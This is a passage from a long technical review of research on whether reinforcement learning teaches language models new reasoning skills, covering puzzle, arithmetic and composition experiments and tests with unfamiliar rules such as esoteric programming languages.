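Practice on easier puzzles could also lead the model to master these. The researchers first trained it on a few very simple kinds of Manufactoria puzzle and then on one of two intermediate kinds. Practice at matching repeated color patterns led to near-complete mastery of the sequence puzzles, but practice at reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold did not, although the two intermediate kinds were about equally difficult. The researchers therefore had to know or guess which kind of practice would be relevant.

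Partial credit failed on a harder kind of puzzle, in which the factory has to put a given sequence at the front of the tape, although painters can only add to the end. One solution is to paint a yellow square as a marker, paint the new sequence after it, and then move the original squares one by one from the front to the back until the yellow one comes up. The partial score rose a little and stopped, and the model never produced a fully correct factory. This is probably because completing only part of the solution earns very little credit. If the sequence is blue-red, for example, a factory that only paints it at the end gives the right result only when the tape is empty or already consists of blue-red pairs. This fits Barzilai and colleagues' analysis, in which learning is hard when correct steps bring no reward until all of them are in place.

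The researchers saw the same long plateau and sudden rise when they trained a model with 14 billion weights on the sequence puzzles, and when they trained the smaller model on programs that simulate bouncing balls. Every 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 specialized chips. Needing that much computation for one kind of puzzle partly supports the skeptics' view that training adds tasks one at a time. It may also explain why tests on mixed sets of problems reveal few such gains, since a model that trains on thousands of unrelated problems rarely returns to any one hard kind often enough to get past the plateau.

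### Long training on many tasks

ProRL, which gained 48 questions and lost 175 in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to extend a model's abilities through long training on a broad mix of problems. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's method, which used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Programs earned credit for the share of tests they passed, and many puzzles also allowed partial credit. Training took about 16,000 hours of chip time over eight successive runs.

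Two changes to the usual training method kept the model improving. Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy, which keeps training stable but eventually limits improvement. The NVIDIA team replaced the reference with a recent version of the model whenever progress stalled. It also filtered out problems that the model currently always solved or always failed. The model could therefore learn from a problem it had always failed only after practice on other problems enabled it to solve that one some of the time.

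The average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, but some of the gain came from learning to format answers correctly. The base model did badly even on simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers between the wrong markers, a mistake it quickly learned to fix. On several harder categories, including some games and visual-pattern puzzles, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The researchers attributed this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggested that the model might need worked examples first.

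Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's first release had a lasting lead on puzzles including one-dimensional patterns, the coloring of graphs with 20 points, and a task called boxnet. ProRL may not have found the methods for these unaided, because its base model had already been trained on reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 had written. Wu and colleagues also took olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved and measured how probable R1's solutions were under each model. A typical token had a probability of about 71% under the base model and about 78% under ProRL. Over a long solution, this difference makes the whole text far more probable under ProRL. But the reasoning was evidently not new to the base model, which had probably learned much of it from R1.

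### The edge of competence

Nobody knows exactly what was in a commercial model's pre-training data, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained their own models from scratch for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. The models had only 100 million weights and were pre-trained entirely on computer-generated arithmetic word problems, about 10 billion tokens in total. Each problem took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on problems from different difficulty ranges, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right.

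| Test problems | Base model | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Higher pass@1, no gain in pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | Higher pass@128 if training used problems in this range |
| 15 to 20 operations | Solves almost none | Higher pass@128 if training used problems with 11 to 14 operations |

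Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that pre-training must have left room for improvement and that the training problems must lie at the model's "edge of competence," where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points when both conditions held, but the gain largely disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

This explains much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics problems that base models could already solve within a few hundred attempts, as in the first row. The Manufactoria puzzles left plenty of room for improvement, but at first they were too hard for the model to learn from the ordinary reward. Training with partial credit improved the model enough for that reward to work.

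Training extended the range of problems the models could solve, since the base model solved almost none of those with 15 to 20 operations. But these problems require more of the same operations, arranged in larger structures, rather than a different kind of solution. In *OMEGA*'s terms, this is closest to exploratory generalization. The models found the longer solutions without examples to copy, but they already knew all the operations required.

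A second experiment tested how much pre-training in a setting models need before reinforcement learning can teach them to solve harder problems there. The researchers pre-trained models on problems of all lengths in one setting, such as animals in a zoo. They varied the amount of data from a second setting, such as teachers in a school, and included only its simplest, two-operation problems. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data, the models did not learn to solve problems in it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning cannot create capabilities from nothing.

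In the second setting, the models' solutions to short problems mostly repeated structures from the first. Their solutions to longer problems more often had different structures, so the models were not just swapping zoo words for school words. It is unclear how the 1% threshold would translate to a large model. Few subjects make up 1% of several trillion training tokens, but a much smaller share could still contain far more examples than these tiny models saw.

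Pre-training on extra text can also supply the missing parts. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, looked for phrases that often appeared in a trained model's failed attempts. One Qwen model wrote "the inverse of A" in 56 attempts, all of them wrong. The researchers further pre-trained the base model on 35 million tokens of passages containing such phrases, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. The new model used the phrase in 2,219 attempts and was right in half of them.

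Some of that change may have occurred because the phrase now came up in easier problems, and overall accuracy rose much less. On GSM8K, the largest reported advantage over adding the same amount of other text was 2.0 points. Still, the method helped in 10 of the 11 settings tested, and the results support Wang and Chen's view that "the base model still sets the limit" on what reinforcement learning can build. Here, people led the model to the skill by choosing the text it was trained on.

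### Why easy examples matter

Prakash and Buvanesh finally got their model to solve the star graphs by replacing half of the training problems with smaller graphs, which had 5 chains of 5 points and which the model could sometimes solve. They kept the training method the same. The model learned to search the small graphs and then applied the same search to the large ones. A model trained only on the small graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, and a model trained on both solved about 85%.

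Other easy graphs did not help, because an easy problem helps only if the quickest way to solve it also works on the hard one. When the small graphs had only 2 chains, the model learned to check two chains and then commit to an answer, which is useless when there are 10. When the chains had only 2 points, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never learned to back out of a wrong chain. In both cases it solved the easy half of its training problems and none of the hard half.

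Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved a theorem about why easy examples can be necessary. In their task, the model sees a jumbled list of one-way links that form two separate chains of n points each. Given a starting point, it has to name the end of that point's chain. The model can move from point to point in its chain of thought, and it stops when it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward if that is the right end. An example is easy if the starting point is near the end of its chain.

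At first, the model only slightly prefers moving forward to moving backward, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. From a distant starting point, it will almost certainly jump between chains before it stops, so it ends up in the right place about half the time. Slightly better steps barely change that rate, so the model's frequent rewards contain almost no information about how to move. But if it starts one step from the end, moving forward immediately earns the reward. Training then strengthens the habit of moving forward, which works from any starting point.

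The theorem says that if a share c of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model will learn to move forward with an error rate of at most ε per step, in a training time that grows no faster than

n² / (c × ε²)

Doubling the length of the chains then makes training at most about four times as long. But if no example starts in, say, the last tenth of a chain, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. The first result also requires the remaining examples to be fairly hard, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think this requirement is a by-product of their proof.

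The proof covers a transformer with one simplified layer, so the researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They tested it on systems of difficulty 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty 15 only | 52.9% |
| Difficulties 1 to 15, equally mixed | 96.2% |
| Difficulties 1 to 10, equally mixed | 91.6% |

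The model did far better when its training included easy problems, even if none of the training problems were as hard as those in the test. A separate experiment indicated that the easy problems themselves mattered, not just the variety they added. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

Training rewarded the model only for its final answers and never showed it how to solve the equations. In a version with a single line of dependencies, the model learned an efficient method, which was to trace the line back from the unknown variable to a known value and then calculate forward. A language model reviewed 100 of the correct solutions and found this method in 98. But Qwen had surely read a great deal of algebra in pre-training, and the theorem assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for the right kind of step. Training adds the ability to repeat that step reliably for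 as long as the problem requires.

### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues gave their models the most direct help. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion weights and repeated a three-part procedure three times. First, they gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem to find which ones it solved rarely or never. Second, they took 20 to 43 of these problems, had a teacher model write careful solutions, and fine-tuned the model on them. Third, they applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a range of problems chosen to be hard but not impossible for the model.

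On two years of the AIME and on MATH-500, this procedure raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, a base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. After the procedure, the models solved 226 of these, and they failed 38 problems that their base models had solved. Wu and colleagues had found the reverse for ProRL, with more losses than gains.

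Some of the gains may have come from more concise answers. Before the procedure, one of the five models, a recent reasoning model distilled from R1, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 with one attempt, while an older, ordinary Qwen model of similar size solved 49.8%. A tight limit on response length would explain the low score, and would mean that the model could have solved some of the "unsolved" problems with more space. This objection applies less to the two Qwen2.5 models and the Llama model, which account for 158 of the 226 newly solved cases.

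Here the teacher's solutions clearly led the model to the method, at least in part. Training on them is a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found can extend a model's abilities. The procedure used strikingly few of these solutions, at most 103 over all three rounds. The researchers compared the full procedure only with the base model and with ordinary reinforcement learning, so they could not tell how much the models would have gained from the teacher's solutions alone.

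A teacher can pass on only what it already knows, which limits this approach for problems that no person or model has solved. Partial credit and easier examples can be used without a known solution. Whoever designs the training only has to recognize progress toward a solution, or know which simpler problems require the same method.

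## Whether models can combine known skills or switch strategy

In most of these successes, a model learned to use one method more reliably or for more steps. If models acquire new reasoning by recombination, they should also be able to join methods they learned separately, and to drop a familiar method when a problem needs a different one. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in small models. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. There is less evidence on whether models can switch methods, and most of it suggests they can't.

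### What training did for OMEGA's three grades

The mathematics test *OMEGA* separately measures whether a model can apply a known method to harder cases, combine methods, and replace one method with another. In each experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems.

The clearest gains were on harder cases. The researchers trained the model on the two lowest levels of difficulty and tested it on the third. On zebra puzzles, where the task is to work out who lives in which house from a list of clues, the model's accuracy was 30% before training. Training raised it by 61 points at the practiced levels and 53 points at the harder one. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points at the practiced levels and 8 points at the harder one. On some kinds of problem, accuracy hardly improved at the higher levels. For greatest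 common divisors, it stayed at 3% at level 5 even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

In the tests of combining skills, the model practiced two skills separately and then attempted problems that needed both. Training improved the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 points, but usually raised accuracy on the combined problems by about 6 points or less. It brought no gain on problems combining common divisors with polynomial roots. The gains were largest for two pairs of skills, at 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in these pairs with a related one reduced the gain, so the gain depended on the particular skills practiced.

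Some of these failures may occur because models are weak at the individual skills. Accuracy on one skill, matching patterns of letters, rose only from 6% to 22%. A model that usually gets this step wrong will fail most problems that require it, however well it combines skills.

In the transformative experiments, training reinforced a tactic that was useless or very slow on the test problems. One training problem asks for the roots of −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240. The usual tactic is to list the fractions that could be roots and try them, which gives 5, 3 and −4/9. The matching test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, whose only real root is not a fraction. It can be solved by substituting x = t − 2/t, which trying fractions does not suggest. The substitution gives t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵ that leads to x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196.

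Accuracy on such test problems often stayed at 0%. It rose by 10 points in one of the seven sets, but there the model was still using the old tactic, on test problems simple enough for it to work. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy on the test problems from 70% to about 40%, even though accuracy rose by 56 points on the kind the model had practiced. Training had made the model use a familiar tactic more often and other methods it already knew less often.

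### Combining features in a bouncing-ball program

DELTA, the set of programming tests that includes the Manufactoria puzzles, gave a different result for combinations of skills. In another part of DELTA, Sun and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to write programs that simulate objects bouncing inside polygonal boxes and give an object's exact position at a chosen time. They trained it separately on six kinds of problem: rotating objects, rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity, several boxes and several objects.

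| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Practiced kinds, basic difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kinds, easy | 50–75% |
| Same kinds, medium | 15–50% |
| Same kinds, hard | Under 10% |
| Two features combined, such as a moving box with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special cases, such as paths that repeat exactly | Near 0% |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the combined problems. The researchers explain the contrast with *OMEGA* by distinguishing two ways of combining skills. Programs combine *structurally*, since separate pieces of code for a moving box and for gravity can both update the same simulation. *OMEGA*'s mathematics problems require *strategic* combination, which means devising a new line of reasoning.

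This is plausible, because language models are trained on a lot of modular code. By contrast, running the two practiced skills one after the other gives the wrong answer in the earlier example of two polynomials with a common factor but no common real root. But the experiments also differed in the model, the subject and the amount of practice (6,000 problems against about 1,000), so we cannot tell from them how much of the contrast comes from the type of combination.

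The failures on special cases are harder to interpret than those in *OMEGA*. An accurate simulator should handle an object that bounces straight up and down even if the model hasn't recognized that the path repeats. The programs may have failed because of rounding errors or mishandled collisions rather than because the model missed that pattern.

### Whether reinforcement learning can teach composition

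Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, offer another explanation for *OMEGA*'s weak result on combinations. Its training never rewarded the model for combining anything. They tested this with 25 functions that change strings of letters. Two of them serve as an example here. Function A removes repeated neighboring letters, and function B adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Starting from "tiheass":

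- A gives "tiheas".
- A followed by B gives "tiheassaehit".
- B followed by A gives "tiheasaehit".

The order matters, so a model cannot get both combinations right by applying the functions in whatever order it likes. The experiment had three stages:

1. A Llama model with 8 billion weights learned each function separately. It first wrote solutions with the definitions visible. The researchers then removed the definitions and trained the model on its correct solutions, so it had to remember what uninformative names such as "func_16" meant.
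2. The model went through reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, such as A followed by B. It earned a reward for the correct final string and saw no worked solutions to pairs.
3. The researchers tested it on functions that they had left out of the second stage, in chains of up to eight.

Practice on pairs of functions raised accuracy to 64% on new pairs. It also raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to about 15% on chains of four. When the second stage used only single functions, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. Yuan and colleagues also tried repeated imitation, in which the model trained on its own correct solutions to the pairs. Its accuracy reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

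Each further function roughly halved the trained model's accuracy, perhaps partly because the intermediate strings differ from those the model practiced on. The practice strings in the first stage had 3 to 10 letters, while "tiheassaehit" has 12, so a third function would act on a longer string than any in that stage.

On chains of five functions, the trained model led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly 1,000. The lead grew with extra attempts, unlike in the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found, so this result counts as extending under the definitions used here.

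The model may have learned something fairly simple, however. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination, for example by discussing only one function. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. Llama had surely read plenty of code with one function inside another, but its long practice on single functions may have taught it to expect just one. If so, reinforcement learning partly removed a habit that the first stage had created.

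Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached the opposite conclusion about learning composition from rewards alone. Their problems use arithmetic with 11 numbers under scrambled names, but the design translates easily into strings. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights would first study worked solutions for A and B separately. Reinforcement learning would then begin with chains of three to five parts, such as A, then B, then a function C that removes vowels, turning "tiheass" into "thssht". On the actual arithmetic problems, this training brought no improvement.

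The researchers then repeated the experiment with two-part chains included in the worked solutions. In the string version, the model would see the full working from "tiheass" through "tiheas" to "tiheassaehit". This time, reinforcement learning brought large gains on chains of three to five parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

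Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two-part problems, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems that had at least three parts, and a model that cannot yet handle two has little chance of learning from those. Their model may still have earned some rewards by luck, because guessing among 11 possible answers succeeds 9% of the time, but a model cannot learn from a lucky guess how to pass a result from one part to the next.

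### Finding the combination

In both experiments, the prompt stated the combination and the model only had to carry it out. Working out which skills to combine is harder. For example, a model might be shown that "tiheass" becomes "tiheassaehit" and have to write a program that makes the same change to other strings.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tests whether models can combine known skills, using 119 operations on colored grids, such as mirroring and recoloring. These form 14,161 ordered pairs, so a model is unlikely to find the right one by luck. Models that had seen examples only of single operations still solved no two-step tasks after reinforcement learning. Adding 250 suitable two-step examples raised the share of two-step tasks solved within 64 attempts to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning then added about 2 percentage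 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. Performance on tasks with three or four steps did not improve.

The two-step examples worked only if they needed two steps. Rotating a string by two places and then by three is the same as rotating it by five, so a model can explain the result with one operation and learn nothing about combining operations. In one comparison, a model with 8 billion weights solved 18.3% of tasks after training on examples that required two steps, but only 0.6% after training on examples with a one-step shortcut. Studies that train models on composed problems without checking for shortcuts may therefore underestimate what such training can teach.

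The number game Countdown also requires a model to find the combination, and reinforcement learning did better here. The player has to reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers, for example making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had practiced with and build expressions of shapes they had not seen in training. The models mastered balanced shapes such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and remained unreliable on shapes with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − b ÷ (c + d).

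Yuan and colleagues also used Countdown to test whether learning to combine skills in one task helps with another. One model had learned the basic skills of Countdown as well as the string functions. Reinforcement learning only on string problems, including some that combined two functions, raised its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers from about 17% to 35%. When the string problems used only single functions, accuracy rose to about 20%. A model that had practiced pairs of functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so practice in combining skills did not make up for missing ones.

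Countdown may suit trial and error better than the grid tasks. Three numbers allow few expressions, and a model can easily check each one with arithmetic before it answers. Checking a guess about a grid requires working out the effect of two operations on every cell.

### Training on composed problems

Training a model on combinations of skills usually works better than training it on each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using list-editing problems. A simple problem might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from zero, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A composed problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. Training on single operations made models better at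 those operations but did little for sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while training on sequences improved both.

They offer a theory of why. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of single operations in practice. A sequence of 30 operations will then contain an error at most 30% of the time, provided it involves the same kinds of situation as the practice did. But the failure rate can be much higher if the sequence often involves situations that were rare in practice, such as the unusually long string in the earlier example. A low error rate on separate skills therefore does not guarantee success at combining them.

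He and colleagues also tested models trained on sequences with tasks that required an additional, unpracticed skill, such as sorting points by several coordinates instead of one. Performance improved only modestly. Like the Countdown result, this suggests that practice in combining skills helps mainly when a model already has all of them.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems. In one example, the original problem is to find the sum of the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The composed problem defines X as this sum and Y as X − 6, then puts Y in place of a number in a second problem, so the model has to solve the first problem to get the number it needs for the second.

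A model with 4 billion weights averaged 30.3% over six tests after training on 12,000 composed problems and 28.1% after training on 12,000 ordinary ones. For a model with 30 billion weights, the averages were 40.7% and 29.2%. Training on a larger set of two-problem chains also improved accuracy on chains of three, from 40% to 69% for the smaller model and from 58% to 78% for the larger. Models trained on ordinary problems could already solve many of these chains, so much of this gain is deepening of an existing ability.

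Xu and colleagues also found that giving the model the value of X removed the benefit, and that putting two unconnected problems in one prompt made training worse than usual. The model evidently has to work out the intermediate result and use it. But some of the benefit may come from difficulty alone. Late in training on the original problems, the smaller model solved about 75% of them on every attempt, and it learns nothing from problems it always solves. If a model solves each of two problems 95% of the time, a group of eight attempts includes a mistake 34% of the time for one problem alone and 56% of the time for the two chained together. Giving the model X makes the chain easier again, so the change in difficulty could also explain why the benefit disappeared.

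Composed examples can be generated automatically. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model answers simple problems, a rule combines its answers into an answer to a larger problem, and the model trains on the result. It then repeats the process with larger problems. Very small models that began by adding numbers of three to seven digits learned to add much longer ones, in a procedure that went up to 23 digits.

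The method depends on the model already being accurate at the individual skills. In a task of finding routes through connected rooms, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% ended at 19.4%.

It also depends on a valid rule for joining the answers. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule adds 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then joins the results as 33105 instead of the correct 3405. Removing cases where the rule fails from the training data solved the problem for addition, and the model still learned to carry digits across the join. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. The strings 01111 and 11200 contain runs of at most four, but joined together they contain a run of six. With these cases removed, the model had no correct examples of the long runs that form at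 a join. Its accuracy was close to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than any run in the parts.

The failure resembles *OMEGA*'s combined problems, because the answers to the parts do not contain the answer to the whole. But where a simple rule does work, Shin and colleagues found that briefly training a model on examples it generated could help later reinforcement learning, especially on tasks the model rarely solved by itself. The model might therefore be able to produce the worked chains that Krishnamurthy and colleagues found necessary, although people still have to decide how to split the problems and join the answers.

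### Reconciling the results on composition

The main experiments gave the models different starting points and different kinds of practice:

| Task | Practice in reinforcement learning | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OMEGA* mathematics | Two skills separately | Problems that merge the skills | Gains usually 6 points or less |
| Bouncing balls | Six features separately | Two features in one program | From near 0% to 60–70% |
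| String functions | Single functions | Chains of three | Near 0% |
| String functions | Pairs | Chains of three | From 5% to about 30% |
| Scrambled arithmetic, no worked chains | Chains of three to five | Chains of three to five | No gain |
| Scrambled arithmetic, worked two-part chains | Chains of three to five | Chains of three to five | Large gains |

Reinforcement learning may be able to build on a rudimentary ability to combine skills but not create one, which would explain most of this pattern. A model may get that ability from worked examples, from pre-training on code, or from problems short enough for it to solve occasionally. The bouncing-ball model needed no practice with combinations, probably because it already knew how to merge pieces of a program. If this explanation is right, Yuan et al. and Krishnamurthy et al. disagree mainly about what a model must be able to do before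 reinforcement learning starts.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by repeating the failed arithmetic experiment with two-part chains added to the reinforcement learning problems, but without worked solutions. If the model then learned to solve longer chains, that would show that occasional success is enough. If it did not, worked examples would matter in some other way. Conversely, the gains in the string experiment should disappear if reinforcement learning started with chains of five or more.

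Neither experiment would settle the question about *OMEGA*, because its combined problems require more than applying skills in sequence. To settle it, researchers would have to reward a model for solving problems that combine some pairs of skills, then test it on problems that combine other pairs. Success on the new pairs would support Yuan and colleagues' objection that the original training gave the model no reason to combine skills, while failure would support the distinction between structural and strategic combination.

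### Choosing a method and finding a new one

A model can also change strategy by switching between methods it already knows, which is easier than finding one it has never used. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment separates these cases. In half of the problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In the other half, it must find the starting number from the result. For example, in a system where 0 follows 10, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. The model can work backward, subtracting 1 to get 2 and then subtracting 3 to get 10, or it can work forward by writing x + 3 + 1 = 3 and solving the equation.

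The researchers gave the model worked solutions to problems with two to five operations. The solutions used only the forward method, only the backward method, or one of the two at random. They then used problems with six to nine operations for reinforcement learning and testing.

| Methods in the worked solutions | Known start: before → after | Unknown start: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
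| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that had seen both methods learned within about 40 training steps to use the right one for each kind of problem. The other two never found the missing method and did little better than guessing on the problems that required it. Qwen had probably encountered both ways of solving equations in pre-training, but that did not help once fine-tuning had taught it only one.

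This may explain some of *OMEGA*'s results. The model had probably read about some of the missing methods in pre-training, but practice with another method made it less likely to try them. Worked solutions that use several methods should help, but they would not help a model find a method that was also missing from its pre-training.

All these failures to change method occurred in models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights that had just practiced on narrow sets of problems. They are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which have learned from far more varied problems. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues tested leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that accuracy fell from near perfect toward zero as problems became more complex. But that test made problems harder without requiring a change of method. On narrow tasks like the bouncing-ball tests,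 the right practice can matter more than size. GPT-5 solved only about 30% of the basic problems with several boxes, while the trained 4-billion-weight model solved 70 to 85% of basic problems.

Testing whether a current model can switch strategies would need a different design, because outsiders cannot control what it has practiced. Researchers could give it a series of problems that one tactic solves easily, then a similar-looking problem on which that tactic fails. They could compare its accuracy on the last problem with its accuracy when given that problem alone. Much lower accuracy after the series would mean that familiar tactics still keep the model from using better ones. High accuracy in both cases would show that the model can switch, but not whether it worked out the second method or remembered it.

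## How models fare on puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Outsiders rarely know which methods a leading model has already seen in training, so test designers have changed the rules of familiar tasks or invented rules that nobody has written about. A model can't pass such a test by recalling a solution, so a pass suggests that it worked one out. But either result can mislead. A model may pass because the invented puzzle is a familiar one with different surface details, or fail because it ran out of room to write or lost track of its earlier moves.

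People who doubt that models acquire new kinds of reasoning relied heavily on these tests, and the results supported their doubts for years, until 2026. That year, the best language model score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, rose from 0.51% in March to 99.9% in September, partly because the test conditions changed.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, 57 + 26 is 83. In base 9, a carry is worth nine instead of ten, so the same digits add up to 84. Anyone who understands carrying can do both with a little care. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used changes like this to test how much of a model's skill depended on familiar conditions. Models of that time, such as GPT-4, did well in base 10 and much worse in other bases, according to MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024).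 When the researchers moved some chess pieces to different starting squares and asked whether moves were legal, the models did no better than guessing.

These results fit the skeptics' premise that ability drops quickly as problems get further from the training data. But developers had not yet trained these models to write long chains of thought, and addition in base 9 is much easier for a model that writes out each carry. Nezhurina and colleagues later found that reasoning models handled altered problems clearly better than ordinary models, though still unevenly. A current model can also run a short program, so it should have no trouble with number bases.

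In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) kept the rules fixed and made the puzzles longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Reasoning models solved the small towers, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help.

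Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions could not fit within the models' output limit, and that some of the team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The reply explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but not all the failures. A solution for ten disks would have fit, and one model that handled 31 moves of the Tower of Hanoi failed a river crossing that takes 11.

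The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so it is a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar rules. It mostly measures whether a model can repeat a known step without error. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will finish a ten-disk tower, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 36% of the time (0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36). More reliable steps or a program would fix this without any new kind of reasoning.

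### Scrambled letters and small models

Researchers can control exactly what a model has seen if they train it from scratch. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, using short strings of letters and two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

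The models were perfect on the pairs of operations they had practiced. After practicing three of the four possible pairs, they got the whole solution right on the fourth 0.01% of the time. In the clearest cases, they always wrote the intermediate string correctly but then almost always gave the wrong answer, as if they had switched to a pair they had practiced.

A model can give correct answers without following new instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested a model that had practiced replacing a word's letters and then shifting their positions, which turns APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. They asked it to shift first, which should give PPLEA and then CCYRN. Both orders produce the same answer. The model still followed the practiced order, so it got every answer right and every intermediate string wrong.

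Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training data. They support this with a theorem about how far errors can rise when the test problems differ from the training problems. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the training set grows, it says

test error ≤ training error + 2 × B × D

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and D is the distance between the two sets of problems, from 0 if they match to 1 if they have nothing in common. This is only an upper limit, so it allows large errors without predicting them. In the experiments with unpracticed pairs, none of the test problems appear in training, which makes D equal to 1. The limit is then at least 2B, although no error can exceed B. A model that solved every new pair perfectly would satisfy the theorem too.

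The experiments are sound, but the models had little need to learn how operations combine. For two operations and two steps, Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem about learning combinations would call for about 12 training tasks, and here only four exist. A model can memorize three pairs as three separate tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that the models quickly picked up a new pair when examples of it made up as little as 0.015% of the training data. They treat the need for such examples as a sign that the skill does not generalize by itself. But the small amount of data suggests that most of the skill was already in place, as it was when Krishnamurthy and colleagues added worked two-part chains to their arithmetic problems.

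### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five programming languages that people invented as jokes or challenges, because the training data of leading commercial models covers almost everything else far more thoroughly. In Brainfuck, for instance, programs are written using only eight one-character commands, which do things such as move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one at a time. Printing the letter A, which computers store as the number 65, takes a program such as `++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.`, which computes 8 × 8 + 1.

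Anything a program can do in Python is possible in these languages. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt contained the language's documentation. A program had to pass all six tests to count as correct.

| Language | What a program looks like | Public repositories on GitHub | Best score by any model |
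|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
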